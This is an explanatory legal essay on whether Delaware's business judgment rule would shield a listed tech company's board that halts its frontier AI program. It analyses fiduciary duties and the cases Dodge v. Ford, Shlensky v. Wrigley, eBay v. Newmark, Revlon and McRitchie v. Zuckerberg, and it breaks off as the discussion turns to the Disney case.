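# Would the business judgment rule protect a listed company's board that halts its AI program?

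## What is the business judgment rule, and what would it mean to halt an AI program?

The business judgment rule is a presumption in American corporate law that, in making a decision, a company's directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Unless shareholders who challenge the decision can rebut one of those points, the court does not judge whether it was wise. The court asks only whether the decision had some rational business purpose, and very few decisions fail that test.

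Suppose the board of a listed technology company receives test results on its newest AI model. The directors spend two weeks reviewing them and hear from the company's safety staff and outside experts. They conclude that training a stronger model would be unsafe, and vote to stop. The share price falls by a fifth, competitors continue training, and within days a shareholder sues the directors for abandoning the company's most promising business. No court has ruled on whether the business judgment rule would protect directors in such a case, so any answer has to be inferred from cases about other things, such as takeover bids and corporate gifts.

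The question matters most for Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft, which are publicly traded and develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Who runs a corporation

Most of the Fortune 500 are Delaware corporations, and other states widely follow Delaware's law on directors' duties, according to Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide for practicing lawyers. That law starts from subsection (a) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, under which the board manages the corporation's business and affairs, or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the corporation's charter provides otherwise.

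Shareholders elect the directors, vote on a short list of fundamental transactions such as mergers, and may sell their shares, but a shareholder with most of the votes still has no right to run the business. In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, ruled that even shareholders with enough votes to amend a company's bylaws could not do so to give themselves the power to appoint and remove its officers. According to Practical Law, that power belongs to the board.

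Stopping a training run is presumably a business decision of the same sort. The board could make it without a shareholder vote. Shareholders who objected could not order the company to resume the work, but they could elect other directors, sell their shares, or sue.

A court that hears such a suit first checks whether the directors had the power to act under the statute, the charter and the bylaws, and then whether they used that power in keeping with their duties. A serious dispute about the power to halt seems unlikely, so the argument would be about the duties.

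### What directors owe, and to whom

The duty of care concerns how directors decide. They must gather the information material to the decision and deliberate on it, though they need not read everything or deliberate indefinitely. According to *The Delaware Way*, an official state account of Delaware corporate law, judges consider how much time the directors had, what they reviewed, how critically they reviewed it and whether they sought expert advice. A lapse becomes a breach only if it amounts to gross negligence, a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful director. In the imagined case, the two weeks and the outside experts would help the board considerably. A board that stopped a multibillion-dollar program after one alarming phone call would be in a much worse position. Delaware also lets a corporation adopt a charter clause that frees its directors from paying damages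 for breach of the duty of care, but not for breach of the duty of loyalty.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders, not for themselves or someone else. Directors breach it by self-dealing or by acting in bad faith, which means intentionally acting for a purpose other than the corporation's best interests or consciously disregarding a known duty. They also may not have the company break the law, however profitable that would be. A shareholder suing over a halt would very likely plead disloyalty, since the obvious accusation is that the directors used other people's money to serve humanity or their own consciences.

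A Delaware court has already rejected an argument close to one that directors might make for halting an AI program, that their shareholders are part of humanity too. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued Meta's directors. He argued that sensible investors diversify and that a diversified investor's returns follow the whole economy, so the directors breached their duties by raising Meta's profits at the economy's expense. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed the claim. He held that Delaware directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the corporation they serve. A corporation that prefers McRitchie's model can write it into its charter.

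An index fund that owns shares across the whole market might well prefer that Meta not build something dangerous. On Laster's reasoning, Meta's directors could not justify a halt by that preference alone and would need a reason based on Meta's own interests.

### What a court actually tests

The standard of conduct is what directors ought to do. The standard of review is the test a court applies to what they did, and it is usually much more lenient. Delaware judges did not acknowledge this difference for a long time, but they now do so openly. Whether the law protects a board that halts an AI program depends almost entirely on it.

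A Delaware court described the standard of conduct for directors in *In re Trados* (2013), a dispute over the sale of the company Trados. Directors must strive, in good faith and on an informed basis, to maximize the corporation's value for the people who own what remains after the company has met its contracts, normally its common stockholders. A court applying the business judgment rule does not decide whether the directors in fact maximized value, so the standard is less of a threat than it appears to a board that has just stopped its most promising business. Likewise, a director who skims the safety reports falls short of the standard of conduct but does not lose in court unless the skimming amounts to gross negligence.

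Delaware has three standards of review. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains that which one applies depends first on the directors' own position, particularly whether they had a conflict of interest.

**The business judgment rule** is the default for boards with a disinterested and independent majority. If such a board drops a product line because it expects losses, a shareholder cannot successfully challenge the decision by arguing that the line would have made a fortune, even if later events prove the shareholder right. The decision need only be "one logical approach to advancing the corporation's objectives", a phrase the Delaware court quoted in *Trados*. A judge will infer bad faith from the decision itself only if it has no rationally conceivable basis. The opinion cites a definition of an irrational decision as one "so blatantly imprudent that it is inexplicable".

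**Enhanced scrutiny** applies in recurring situations where even independent directors may be swayed by their own interests. The usual example is a hostile takeover bid, because directors who fight off the bidder also keep their seats. The burden shifts to the directors to show that they had reasonable grounds to see a danger to the company and that their response was reasonable in relation to it. When a board sells the company, courts apply a version of the same test and ask whether the directors acted reasonably to get the best value available.

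Courts apply **entire fairness** when directors have actual conflicts, as in *Trados*. The sale of the company entitled the preferred shareholders, mostly venture capital funds, to collect up to $57.9 million before anyone else. They received about $52 million and the common shareholders received nothing. The plaintiff proved that six of the seven directors were not disinterested and independent. Two were managers who received personal payments from the deal (one got $2.34 million), and three owed duties to funds that held the preferred stock. The defendants therefore had to prove fair dealing and a fair price, and an honest belief that the deal was fair would not have been enough. The Delaware court pointed out that a finding of conflict determines which test applies but does not establish a breach.

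A court would presumably start with the business judgment rule, because a halt is not in itself a takeover defense or a sale of the company, and in the ordinary case no director makes money from it. A shareholder who sued would have to persuade the court not to apply the rule.

### Why courts defer

The usual argument for the rule is that managing the company is the board's job, and a judge who redid every contested decision would be taking it over. The other main argument is that business decisions are risky and many good ones fail, so directors would become timid if they expected a court to treat each loss as negligence. According to the State of Delaware, rational shareholders would not want timid directors, which is also why the standard for care is gross negligence and why the charter clause on damages exists.

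The argument from risk fits a halt awkwardly, because it concerns directors who take a business risk and lose, while a board that halts is declining a venture. The board would have to reply that a halt is also a very large bet, since it accepts a certain loss of revenue now to avoid a disaster that may never come, and that the rule's wording does not favor bold decisions over cautious ones. That reply seems right. The argument from the division of labor between boards and courts applies more easily, because whether a model is too dangerous to build on is a contested technical forecast that a judge is badly placed to make again after the fact.

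People sometimes add that unhappy shareholders can vote the directors out or sell their shares. This argument is weaker at a company whose founder holds most of the votes, because outside shareholders can only sell, and after a halt they would be selling at the lower price. The rule does not depend on this argument, though a plaintiff's lawyer would surely point out the weakness.

### Three degrees of halt

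"Halting an AI program" can mean several things, which differ a great deal in what they cost.

- **Delaying a release.** The model exists, and the company holds it back for more testing or better safeguards.
- **Suspending the training of stronger models.** The company keeps selling the models it has but builds nothing more capable until some condition changes. This is what the board in the imagined case voted for.
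- **Closing the program for good.** The company gives up frontier AI, and its researchers and chips go to other work or other owners.

A delay costs some months of sales, and the board can end it at its next meeting. A suspension may cost little at first, because existing products still earn money, but the company falls further behind each month its competitors continue. A closure is hard to undo, since the people who could restart the work will have left. The business judgment rule has no separate test for large decisions, so in principle it covers all three. In practice, a board that gave up more would need to explain its decision more fully.

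AI companies already suspend or delay models, though not always by choice. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the two months or so before late July 2026, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to put off the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after US officials judged that it had similar capabilities. A board can easily justify a halt to an angry shareholder if the government required it, but a halt that nobody ordered is harder to defend.

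### Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

Alphabet and Meta are Delaware corporations. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) states that the company must indemnify its directors as far as Delaware law permits. Meta's shareholders were still suing its board in the Delaware Court of Chancery in October 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, so Delaware law does not govern its directors' duties.

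The companies also differ in who holds the votes. The Alphabet document and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) show that the founders of Alphabet and Meta own a special class of stock with ten votes a share. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) gives a later figure for Meta, from November 2026.

| Company | State | Votes per share | Founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
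| Alphabet | Delaware | Class A: one; Class B: ten; Class C: none | Larry Page 27.4%, Sergey Brin 25.3% (April 2026) |
| Meta | Delaware | Class A: one; Class B: ten; new Class C: none | Mark Zuckerberg 60.6% (November 2026) |
| Microsoft | Washington | One class, one vote | No controlling founder |

The founders hold a far larger share of the votes than of the stock. Page and Brin's Class B shares make up about 6% of all Alphabet shares, based on the share counts in its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), yet carry over half the votes. Neither man has a majority alone, but Zuckerberg does at Meta, with about 13.5% of its shares as of April. Meta's new non-voting shares, the subject of the October lawsuit, let it raise money without diluting his voting power. Even without them, Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling stock before he lost his majority, as Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg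 told Meta directors he might leave California*, reported from a company filing.

A founder with a majority of the votes could replace a board that halted the program against his wishes, or one that refused to halt it. But he could not order a halt as a shareholder. The order would have to come from the directors, or from him as chief executive, the position Zuckerberg holds at Meta.

On paper, the boards of Meta and Alphabet both have the independent majority that the business judgment rule requires. Meta classed 11 of its 12 nominees for 2026 as independent, and Alphabet classed 7 of 10, the exceptions being Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Delaware judge would look beyond these labels and examine each director's independence in relation to the decision under challenge. Alphabet's outside directors do share the shareholders' financial interest, because each must hold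 company stock worth $1 million or more and would lose money if a halt sank the price.

Both boards have also told shareholders that AI is central to the business. Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, wrote in the proxy statement that the board had overseen the development of frontier models and the company's plan for "personal superintelligence". John Hennessy, who chairs Alphabet's board, credited AI with improving Search, YouTube and the cloud business, and noted a new committee for regulatory and operational risks. A halt would reverse a strategy that these directors have publicly endorsed. Boards are entitled to change long-term strategy, but a plaintiff would cite the earlier statements and ask what had changed before the vote to halt.

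### The calls of 2026

Until recently, a voluntary halt at one of these companies was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Their main worry was AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. Nolan reported that the signatories included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. A call for an actual slowdown followed in September, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed it.

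None of these people can bind a board, but they are the kind of experts directors would consult before a halt, and a board that acted on their advice would have gone some way toward meeting its duty of care. In their July statement, however, they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Experts also told Nolan that no single company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk ceding ground to less cautious competitors, and a shareholder suing over a one-company halt could quote them.

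## What did the courts decide in Dodge v. Ford, Shlensky v. Wrigley and eBay v. Newmark?

A shareholder suing over a halt would very likely cite *Dodge v. Ford* and *eBay v. Newmark*, and the directors' lawyers would answer with *Shlensky v. Wrigley*. In each case, a minority shareholder complained that the people in control were giving up profit for some other purpose. Lawyers and commentators often cite these cases for more than the judges decided, so this section describes what each shareholder asked for and what the court ordered.

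### Dodge v. Ford: the dividend and the factory

In 1916 Ford Motor was one of the most profitable companies in the world. Justice Ostrander of the Michigan Supreme Court recorded in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) that it had made almost $60 million in the year to July 31, 1916, and had a surplus of about $112 million and nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds. Henry Ford owned 58% of the stock, and nobody could join the board without his approval. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, early investors who by then made their own cars, owned 10%.

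The company had paid a regular dividend of $1.2 million a year, and between December 1911 and October 1915 it added special dividends of $41 million. Ford then decided to stop the special dividends indefinitely. He wanted to use the money to double the Highland Park plant and build a smelter on the River Rouge, where the company would make its own iron. He also cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could have sold every car it made at the old price. Ostrander estimated that the price cut would cost the company at least $48 million a year.

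Ford told the newspapers that his ambition was to employ still more men and "to spread the benefits of this industrial system to the greatest possible number". The Dodges wrote to ask for at least half of the cash surplus. Ford's son Edsel, the company's secretary, replied that a larger dividend would be unwise, though the board would consider their views. The Dodges sued on November 2, 1916. They now asked the court to stop the expansion, order a dividend of at least 75% of the cash surplus, and require the company to distribute nearly all future earnings.

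Ford's written answer to the suit gave a respectable business defense. The company had grown rich by cutting prices and raising output for eight or ten years, and it was far behind on its orders. The smelter would provide better and cheaper iron, which Ostrander calculated might save nine or ten dollars a car. Ford denied that the board had cut the price for any reason except "the permanent good of the company".

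Ford did much worse as a witness. Ostrander concluded from the testimony that Ford thought the company had made too much money and should share it with the public, and that he thought shareholders should be content with whatever he chose to give them. Kawaguchi, who collected documents from the trial, quotes the law professor Todd Henderson's view that no corporate defendant has ever testified much worse.

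The trial court gave the Dodges most of what they wanted. It ordered a dividend of $19,275,385.96, half of the cash surplus, minus the special dividends the company had paid since the suit began. It also permanently barred the smelter and any further growth in the company's fixed assets, partly on the theory that Michigan law capped a corporation's capital. In February 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend and reversed nearly everything else.

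Ostrander started from the undisputed rule that directors decide whether to pay a dividend, and that a court interferes only for fraud, bad faith or an abuse of discretion amounting to a breach of good faith. The planned expansion would cost about $24.2 million. If the company had paid all of that at once, it would still have had nearly $30 million left, with more cash arriving every day. He concluded that even if the plan was good for the company, the directors had a duty to distribute "a very large sum of money". Ford himself, with 58% of the stock, stood to receive about $11.2 million of it and the Dodges about $1.9 million.

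The famous passage comes earlier in the opinion. Ford's lawyers had argued that a court should not inquire into directors' motives, humanitarian or otherwise, as long as the directors acted within their lawful powers. Ostrander replied that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors, he said, may choose the means to that end but may not change the end. He accepted a company hospital for employees as an incidental expense, but not a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense.

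The part of the ruling most relevant to a halt is the judge's refusal to stop Ford's expansion, even though he had criticized the motives that helped produce it. He wrote that the company could raise its prices again at any time, that nobody could reliably estimate the long-run results of a larger business, and that "the judges are not business experts." He was not satisfied that the directors' alleged motives, as reflected in how they ran the business, threatened the shareholders. Ford had to pay out some cash, but he kept his factory, his low prices and his control over wages.

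Four justices joined this opinion. Justice Moore wrote separately. According to Casebriefs' *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, he thought the size of the surplus was reason enough to order a payment.

### Shlensky v. Wrigley: the ballpark without lights

In 1966 the Chicago Cubs were the only one of the twenty major league baseball teams that played no night games at home. That year, 932 of the 1,620 games took place at night, according to Studybuddy Pro's *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a study aid for law students. Philip Wrigley, who owned 80% of the club and was its president, refused to install lights.

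According to the legal news site Above the Law, William Shlensky was a 27-year-old lawyer who owned two shares in the Chicago Cubs, which his father had given him on his fourteenth birthday. The Cubs had lost money on their operations every year from 1961 to 1965. Shlensky blamed low weekday attendance, noting that the Chicago White Sox drew about as many people as the Cubs at weekends but far more on weekdays, when they generally played at night. He brought a derivative suit, meaning that he sued on the corporation's behalf and any recovery would go to it. He sought damages and an order that the directors install lights and schedule night games.

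Shlensky's complaint accused Wrigley of acting on his personal opinions that baseball is a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighborhood around the park. It alleged that Wrigley had admitted he was not interested in whether lights would make the club money, and that the other directors let him have his way. As alleged, Wrigley's conduct seems nearly as careless of his fellow shareholders as Ford's.

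The trial court dismissed Shlensky's complaint before hearing evidence, and an Illinois appellate court affirmed in 1968. The appellate court applied the rule, as summarized in Casebriefs' *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, that such a suit requires conduct by the directors that borders on fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. Shlensky had alleged none. He had cited *Dodge*, but the court read that Michigan decision as requiring fraud or a breach of good faith, and noted that the Michigan court had declined to interfere with Ford's expansion.

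The judges also supplied business reasons that, according to Shlensky, Wrigley had never given. They said a director might well consider whether customers would come to a park in a declining neighborhood, and that the club had a long-run interest in the value of its property. They also found that Shlensky had not adequately shown a loss, because he had not shown that extra ticket sales would exceed the cost of the lights and of playing at night. They added that they had not decided whether Wrigley was right.

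*Shlensky* would be a very favorable precedent for directors who halted an AI program, because the facts are similar. Shlensky wanted a court to push a company into a profitable activity that its board had declined for the sake of outsiders. But the decision came from an Illinois appellate court, so it does not bind Delaware judges, even though the Cubs were a Delaware corporation, as the casebook introduction H2O's *Shlensky v. Wrigley* notes. The Illinois test also gives a plaintiff fewer grounds than modern Delaware law does, since it leaves out gross negligence. And the club was giving up some ticket revenue, which is small compared with the business that a halted AI program might have produced.

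The 1968 Shlensky ruling protected the directors' choice not to install lights at Wrigley Field for as long as they wanted to keep making it. A later owner, the Tribune Company, wanted lights, but by then residents' objections had reached the legislature. According to Illinois Courts, state and city laws blocked night games at the park, and the Illinois Supreme Court upheld those laws in October 1985 after the Cubs challenged them. The Cubs did not play at home under lights until August 1988. A board's decision to suspend AI training would likewise last only as long as the directors chose to keep it in place.

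### eBay v. Newmark: three measures, three tests

The classified-ads site craigslist had about 34 employees, an office in an old Victorian house in San Francisco and three shareholders. Nearly all its ads were free, and it charged only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. The chancellor, or senior judge, of the Delaware Court of Chancery at the time was Chandler (2010). After a nine-day trial, he found in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* that the company made no great effort to maximize profits but still led its market.

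Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist, owned 42.6% of the stock, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, owned 29%. They had agreed to vote together to keep each other on the board. eBay owned the other 28.4%, which it had bought for $32 million in 2004. Half of that went to a departing shareholder who had pressed the company to earn more, and Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each. The contract allowed eBay to compete with craigslist, but if it did, it would lose its veto over various corporate decisions and gain the right to sell its shares freely.

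In June 2007 eBay launched a rival site, Kijiji, across the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its craigslist shares. eBay refused and offered to buy theirs. After consulting their lawyers for six months, the two men, acting as directors, adopted three measures against eBay on January 1, 2008. eBay sued over all three, but it did not ask the court to make craigslist charge for its ads.

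The case is best known for a poison pill, or rights plan. A pill lets existing shareholders buy new stock for almost nothing once somebody acquires more than a set stake, and the dilution is so severe that buyers stay below the limit. Craigslist set the limit at 15% for outsiders, so eBay could not sell its 28.4% stake to a single buyer. Chandler applied enhanced scrutiny, the usual test for a pill, so Newmark and Buckmaster had to justify the pill.

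They said that after both of them had died, eBay might buy shares from their heirs and turn a public service into a moneymaker. They relied on an earlier case in which the Delaware courts had let Time Inc. defend its journalistic culture against a bidder. Chandler replied that those courts had not treated corporate culture as worth protecting for its own sake. In his view craigslist's free ads were a sales tactic, and the two men had not seriously tried to prove that their way of running the site produced value for shareholders. He canceled the pill, finding as a fact that they had adopted it to punish eBay for competing. It was also a poor way to achieve their stated goal, because they could run craigslist as they liked for as long as they held the majority, whatever eBay did with its shares.

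In rejecting Newmark and Buckmaster's defense, Chancellor Chandler wrote the passage that a plaintiff suing over an AI halt would quote first. He reasoned that because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, they had a duty as directors to promote the corporation's value for its shareholders. He wrote, "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He could not accept a policy that openly sought not to maximize the company's economic value.

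People who quote this sentence tend to leave out its qualification that Chandler was rejecting the policy "for the purposes of implementing the Rights Plan". A few pages earlier he had explained that a court reviewing the same kind of policy under the business judgment rule will not question a rational judgment that gifts to charity, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders. Concern for other people must lead "at some point" to value for shareholders, but under that rule the directors judge whether it will. Under enhanced scrutiny, Newmark and Buckmaster had to persuade the judge that it would, and they had hardly tried.

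The second measure, a staggered board, survived because Chandler reviewed it under the business judgment rule. Shareholders had previously elected all three directors together, so eBay could put all its votes on one candidate and be sure of a seat. Newmark and Buckmaster changed this so that only one seat came up each year, and eBay could no longer win any seat on its own. eBay argued that the two men had a personal interest in the change and had acted in bad faith. Chandler disagreed, because they made no money from it and Delaware law does not entitle a minority shareholder to a director. He therefore applied the business judgment rule and looked for any rational purpose. Keeping a competitor from hearing confidential boardroom discussions was plainly one, even if the board could have achieved this in other ways.

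The last measure was an offer of new stock. Shareholders could get one new share for every five on which they gave craigslist a right of first refusal, meaning the right to match an outside buyer's offer. All three shareholders got the same terms, but only eBay would have been giving up unrestricted shares, because Newmark's and Buckmaster's already carried such a restriction in each other's favor. eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9%, just under the 25% it would have needed to elect a director even without the staggered board. Newmark and Buckmaster had approved the deal as directors and profited from it as shareholders, so Chandler required them to prove entire fairness. They failed to prove that the price was fair, which was enough for him to cancel the share issue too.

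eBay got its percentage back and could again sell its shares as a block. It did not get its board seat or its legal fees. Chandler found that the two men had sincerely believed all three measures to be lawful. He did not order them to sell advertising, raise fees or earn a dollar more, and craigslist could go on giving away its ads.

### What the scholars dispute

The argument over *Dodge* is partly about whether the famous passage is law. In her 2008 essay *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford*, the corporate law professor Lynn Stout argued that the passage was dictum, a remark the court did not need in order to decide the case, and that the decision is better understood as protecting minority shareholders from an overbearing controlling shareholder. She added that Delaware's courts had almost entirely ignored the decision.

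The opinion itself gives her view good support. Ostrander ordered the dividend after assuming that the expansion served the company, so the result follows from the surplus and his calculation based on it. Earlier scholarship also supports her view. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, cites Merrick Dodd, who wrote in 1932 that neither the opinion's language nor the relief granted necessarily committed the court to maximum profit for shareholders. Einer Elhauge made a similar point in 2005. A fair reply is that the court had to answer the argument by Ford's lawyers that motives were irrelevant before it could decide how far to trust the directors.

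Jonathan Macey answered Stout in the same journal. He thought *Dodge* stated the law correctly but that judges hardly ever enforce the duty to maximize profit, and he described *Dodge* as the one time anybody had. Chandler later cited Macey's essay and *Revlon*, a Delaware takeover case, to support the view that a board may do things that do not seem to maximize profit directly, provided they have some plausible connection to a business purpose that benefits shareholders in the end.

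Two years after Stout's essay, the Delaware judge Chandler said something close to what Ostrander said in 1919. This weakens her argument that the idea has no basis in Delaware law, though it does not make *Dodge* binding there. It also leaves the question of remedies unchanged, since Chandler said it while canceling a poison pill.

Roe argues that Ford had a commercial motive he could not safely admit, contrary to the usual story that he could have won easily by giving business reasons and lost because he sounded like a philanthropist. Ford's assembly line had won about 90% of its market. To keep that position, he needed the River Rouge plant and workers who would put up with the assembly line and stay out of a union, which was why he paid his celebrated wage of five dollars a day. If he had told a court that he was sharing monopoly profits with his workers to protect the monopoly, he would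 have offended both the workers and the customers.

Others have suggested that Ford cut the dividends to starve the Dodges' car company of cash, or to make them sell their shares cheaply. Roe accepts that this may have been part of his motive but thinks the wages and the factory cost far more than Ford could have gained from squeezing the Dodges. He also finds the Michigan decision inconsistent, because the judges deferred to the board on building the plant but overruled it on how to pay for the plant. The company did run out of cash in 1920.

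Roe's account is persuasive on the economics, but its claim about Ford's state of mind is harder to prove. Ford's written answer gave many commercial reasons, including the backlog of orders and the cheaper iron, so he was willing to state some of them in public. Whatever his real motive, the judges ruled on the one they believed he had. A board that gave a kinder reason for a halt than the real one, for the sake of its staff or its customers, would also risk a court believing it.

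Scholars still disagreed about Dodge v. Ford in 2023. Robert Rhee argued that year that scholars writing long after 1919 had made the case famous as a statement of shareholder primacy, the view that directors must put shareholders first. Some of the textbooks that Roe lists do describe it mainly as the rare case in which a court ordered a dividend. But in *The Battle of River Rouge*, a chapter of a book defending shareholder value, Bainbridge (2023) calls it the seminal case on directors' duties and profit.

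The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. Stout thought directors were free to consider interests other than the shareholders'. Macey thought they were not, but that a court would almost never catch them unless they admitted it. Under either view, a board considering a halt would worry about the reason its directors give.

### A halt beside the three cases

| | Dodge | Shlensky | eBay |
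|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the company | Ford, 58% | Wrigley, 80% | Newmark and Buckmaster, 71.6% together |
| Motive | Sharing gains with workers and the public, largely admitted | Daytime baseball and the neighborhood, alleged but never tried | Keeping craigslist a public service, admitted; punishing eBay, found by the judge |
| What shareholders went without | Cash already in the bank | Possible extra ticket revenue | Part of eBay's stake, a sure board seat, freedom to sell as a block |
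| Test | Abuse of discretion or bad faith | Business judgment rule | Enhanced scrutiny, business judgment rule and entire fairness, one for each measure |
| Result | Dividend ordered, expansion allowed | Suit dismissed | Pill and share issue canceled, staggered board upheld |

All three companies had someone in firm control, and two of them had only a handful of shareholders, who could not easily sell. The Dodges complained that they could sell only at a sacrifice. Zuckerberg's majority gives him similar control of Meta, but shares in Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft trade every day, so an unhappy owner can sell. Courts have been most willing to intervene where a controller was mistreating minority shareholders who could not easily leave. A halt decided by an independent board at a widely held company would look quite different.

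A board that announced it was halting its AI program for humanity's sake, whatever the cost to shareholders, would repeat Ford's mistake, and a plaintiff could also quote Chandler against it. Wrigley's case suggests that a court may find a business reason the directors never gave, but a board would be unwise to count on that. The Illinois judges had to suppose only that the neighborhood might decline slightly and the team might lose a few customers. A Delaware judge might be less willing to supply a reason for directors who had said plainly that shareholders' interests did not matter to them.

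A halt would also deprive shareholders of profits that are only a forecast, like Shlensky's ticket sales. Nobody can say what a more powerful AI model would earn after the costs of training, lawsuits and accidents. Ford, by contrast, withheld money the company already had, and Ostrander could calculate to the dollar how much it could spare. Nor would a halt treat some shareholders worse than others, as the craigslist share issue did. But a company that stopped buying chips would soon have billions of dollars it had meant to spend, and if the board let the money pile up, shareholders could bring a claim like the Dodges'. The board could remove the basis for that claim, which was the only ground on which Ford lost, by paying out what the company did not need.

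The Dodges called Ford's spending reckless and asked the court to stop it, whereas shareholders of a company that halted its AI program would ask a court to make it spend. Ostrander refused the Dodges' request on the grounds that judges cannot reliably estimate the results of a large expansion, and that reasoning applies equally to an order to resume one. None of the three courts told a company to enter a business or to run one more profitably.

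The test a court applies probably matters more than the other three points. Under the business judgment rule, a court would presumably uphold a halt, as Chandler upheld the staggered board. It would be much less forgiving if the directors also adopted a poison pill to keep out a bidder who meant to restart the work. To defend the pill, they would have to prove that the halt served the company's shareholders. Newmark and Buckmaster failed to prove roughly the same thing about free advertising.

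## Which reasons for halting would a Delaware court accept?

A Delaware court would probably accept any honest reason that connects a halt to the company's long-run value, even if the connection is loose and can't be proved. Directors may consider the interests of outsiders, as long as they believe that protecting those people also serves the shareholders. A court would probably not accept a halt that the directors ordered after concluding it was bad for the shareholders. All of this is inference, because the decided cases concern cosmetics, an art museum and Florida politics rather than halting AI programs.

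### The Revlon test

The standard wording comes from *Revlon*, a 1986 takeover case in the Delaware Supreme Court. Pantry Pride was trying to buy the cosmetics maker Revlon against its board's wishes. As a defense, Revlon bought back 10 million of its own shares, paying mostly with notes, a form of interest-bearing debt. Pantry Pride bid $56.25 a share and announced that it would top any offer from Forstmann Little, a friendlier buyer. The board still agreed to sell to Forstmann for $57.25 a share, and Forstmann promised to support the value of the notes, whose market price had fallen.

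Revlon's directors argued they were entitled to protect the noteholders. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that a board may look after groups other than shareholders, but only if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". It found no such benefits in an auction, and held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Vice Chancellor Laster later explained that a company that stays in business may gain from treating its lenders well, because it will want to borrow again, but Revlon was about to be taken over, so protecting the noteholders could not benefit its shareholders.

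A company that stops frontier AI work but keeps selling advertising and cloud services will still deal with regulators, customers and employees, who will remember how it behaved. Its board can therefore rely on the part of the *Revlon* ruling that lets directors consider the interests of such groups, provided that doing so has a rationally related benefit for stockholders.

The court did not say how large the benefits must be. A board presumably could not justify giving up an enormous business by citing a week of good publicity, because directors must honestly believe that the decision as a whole is good for the company. If they do, a judge applying the business judgment rule will not weigh the benefits against the lost business.

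### What McRitchie wanted from Meta

James McRitchie sued Meta's directors to try to remove the condition that a board may consider outsiders' interests only when doing so benefits the company. His complaint drew on internal documents that a whistleblower had disclosed. It alleged that Meta's own researchers had linked heavier Instagram use to worse body-image problems in one in three teenage girls, and that Zuckerberg had refused changes to Facebook's algorithm that would have calmed the site but somewhat reduced its use. Meta's board had told shareholders about $5 billion in safety spending, but in 2021 alone the company spent $44 billion buying back its own stock.

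McRitchie objected that these choices served Meta at the economy's expense. He added that directors with large holdings of Meta stock had a conflict of interest, because they gained more from the company's success than a diversified investor would. If he had been right, the directors would have had to prove entire fairness, which in practice would have meant a trial on whether Facebook was good for the economy.

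No Delaware court had ever stated that directors' duties are firm-specific, meaning tied to the one company they serve. Laster thought the point so basic that nobody had needed to state it, and he inferred it from the higher court's decisions in other disputes. In one, a company used a contractual right to buy out its retired employees' shares at $162.46 each, shortly before a sale that brought the remaining holders about $700 a share. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors owed the retirees no fiduciary duty in using that right, although the retirees were shareholders. In merger cases, judges ask whether the price is good for the shareholders of the company being sold and never ask whether they also own stock in the buyer. Judges also usually treat a director's own shareholding as a healthy incentive, whereas McRitchie saw it as a conflict.

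McRitchie's best argument was about externalities, the costs that a business imposes on outsiders, such as pollution. Laster took the worry seriously but thought Delaware corporate law was the wrong tool, because a company that disliked a strict Delaware rule could incorporate in another state. He also cited work by Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who warn that directors serving diversified investors might cause other harms. If competitors have the same owners, they could all cut output and raise prices, which would benefit the owners and hurt everyone else. Safety advocates might welcome AI companies halting work together to suit their common shareholders, but the halt could also draw antitrust scrutiny.

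The ruling restricts a board worried about a catastrophe less than it first appears to. McRitchie had complained that firm-specific duties force directors to ignore harm to society. Laster called this a caricature. He wrote that directors can and should consider effects on the economy and society when they judge what will make the company valuable over the long term. He added that a company whose conduct makes it a "pariah" will not create lasting value for its shareholders. Lawyers for a board that halted its AI program would surely quote that passage.

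Suppose the directors fear that a future model could help someone shut down hospitals and power grids across a continent. They may consider all the resulting harm to the company, including lawsuits, emergency regulation, lost customers and staff departures, but they cannot treat patients' deaths as a separate reason that outweighs the company's interests. This limit matters more as the disaster gets larger, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Once the shares would be worthless, further harm to the public adds nothing to the loss that directors must consider.

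An exception would apply if the company's lawyers concluded that further training would be illegal. The board could then stop without showing that obeying the law was profitable.

### Care, purpose and the Disney definition

The main Delaware guide to what counts as bad faith is the state Supreme Court's 2006 decision in a shareholder suit against Disney's directors. Disney had hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and soon dismissed him. The shareholders sued over his hiring and his severance payment, but the directors won.

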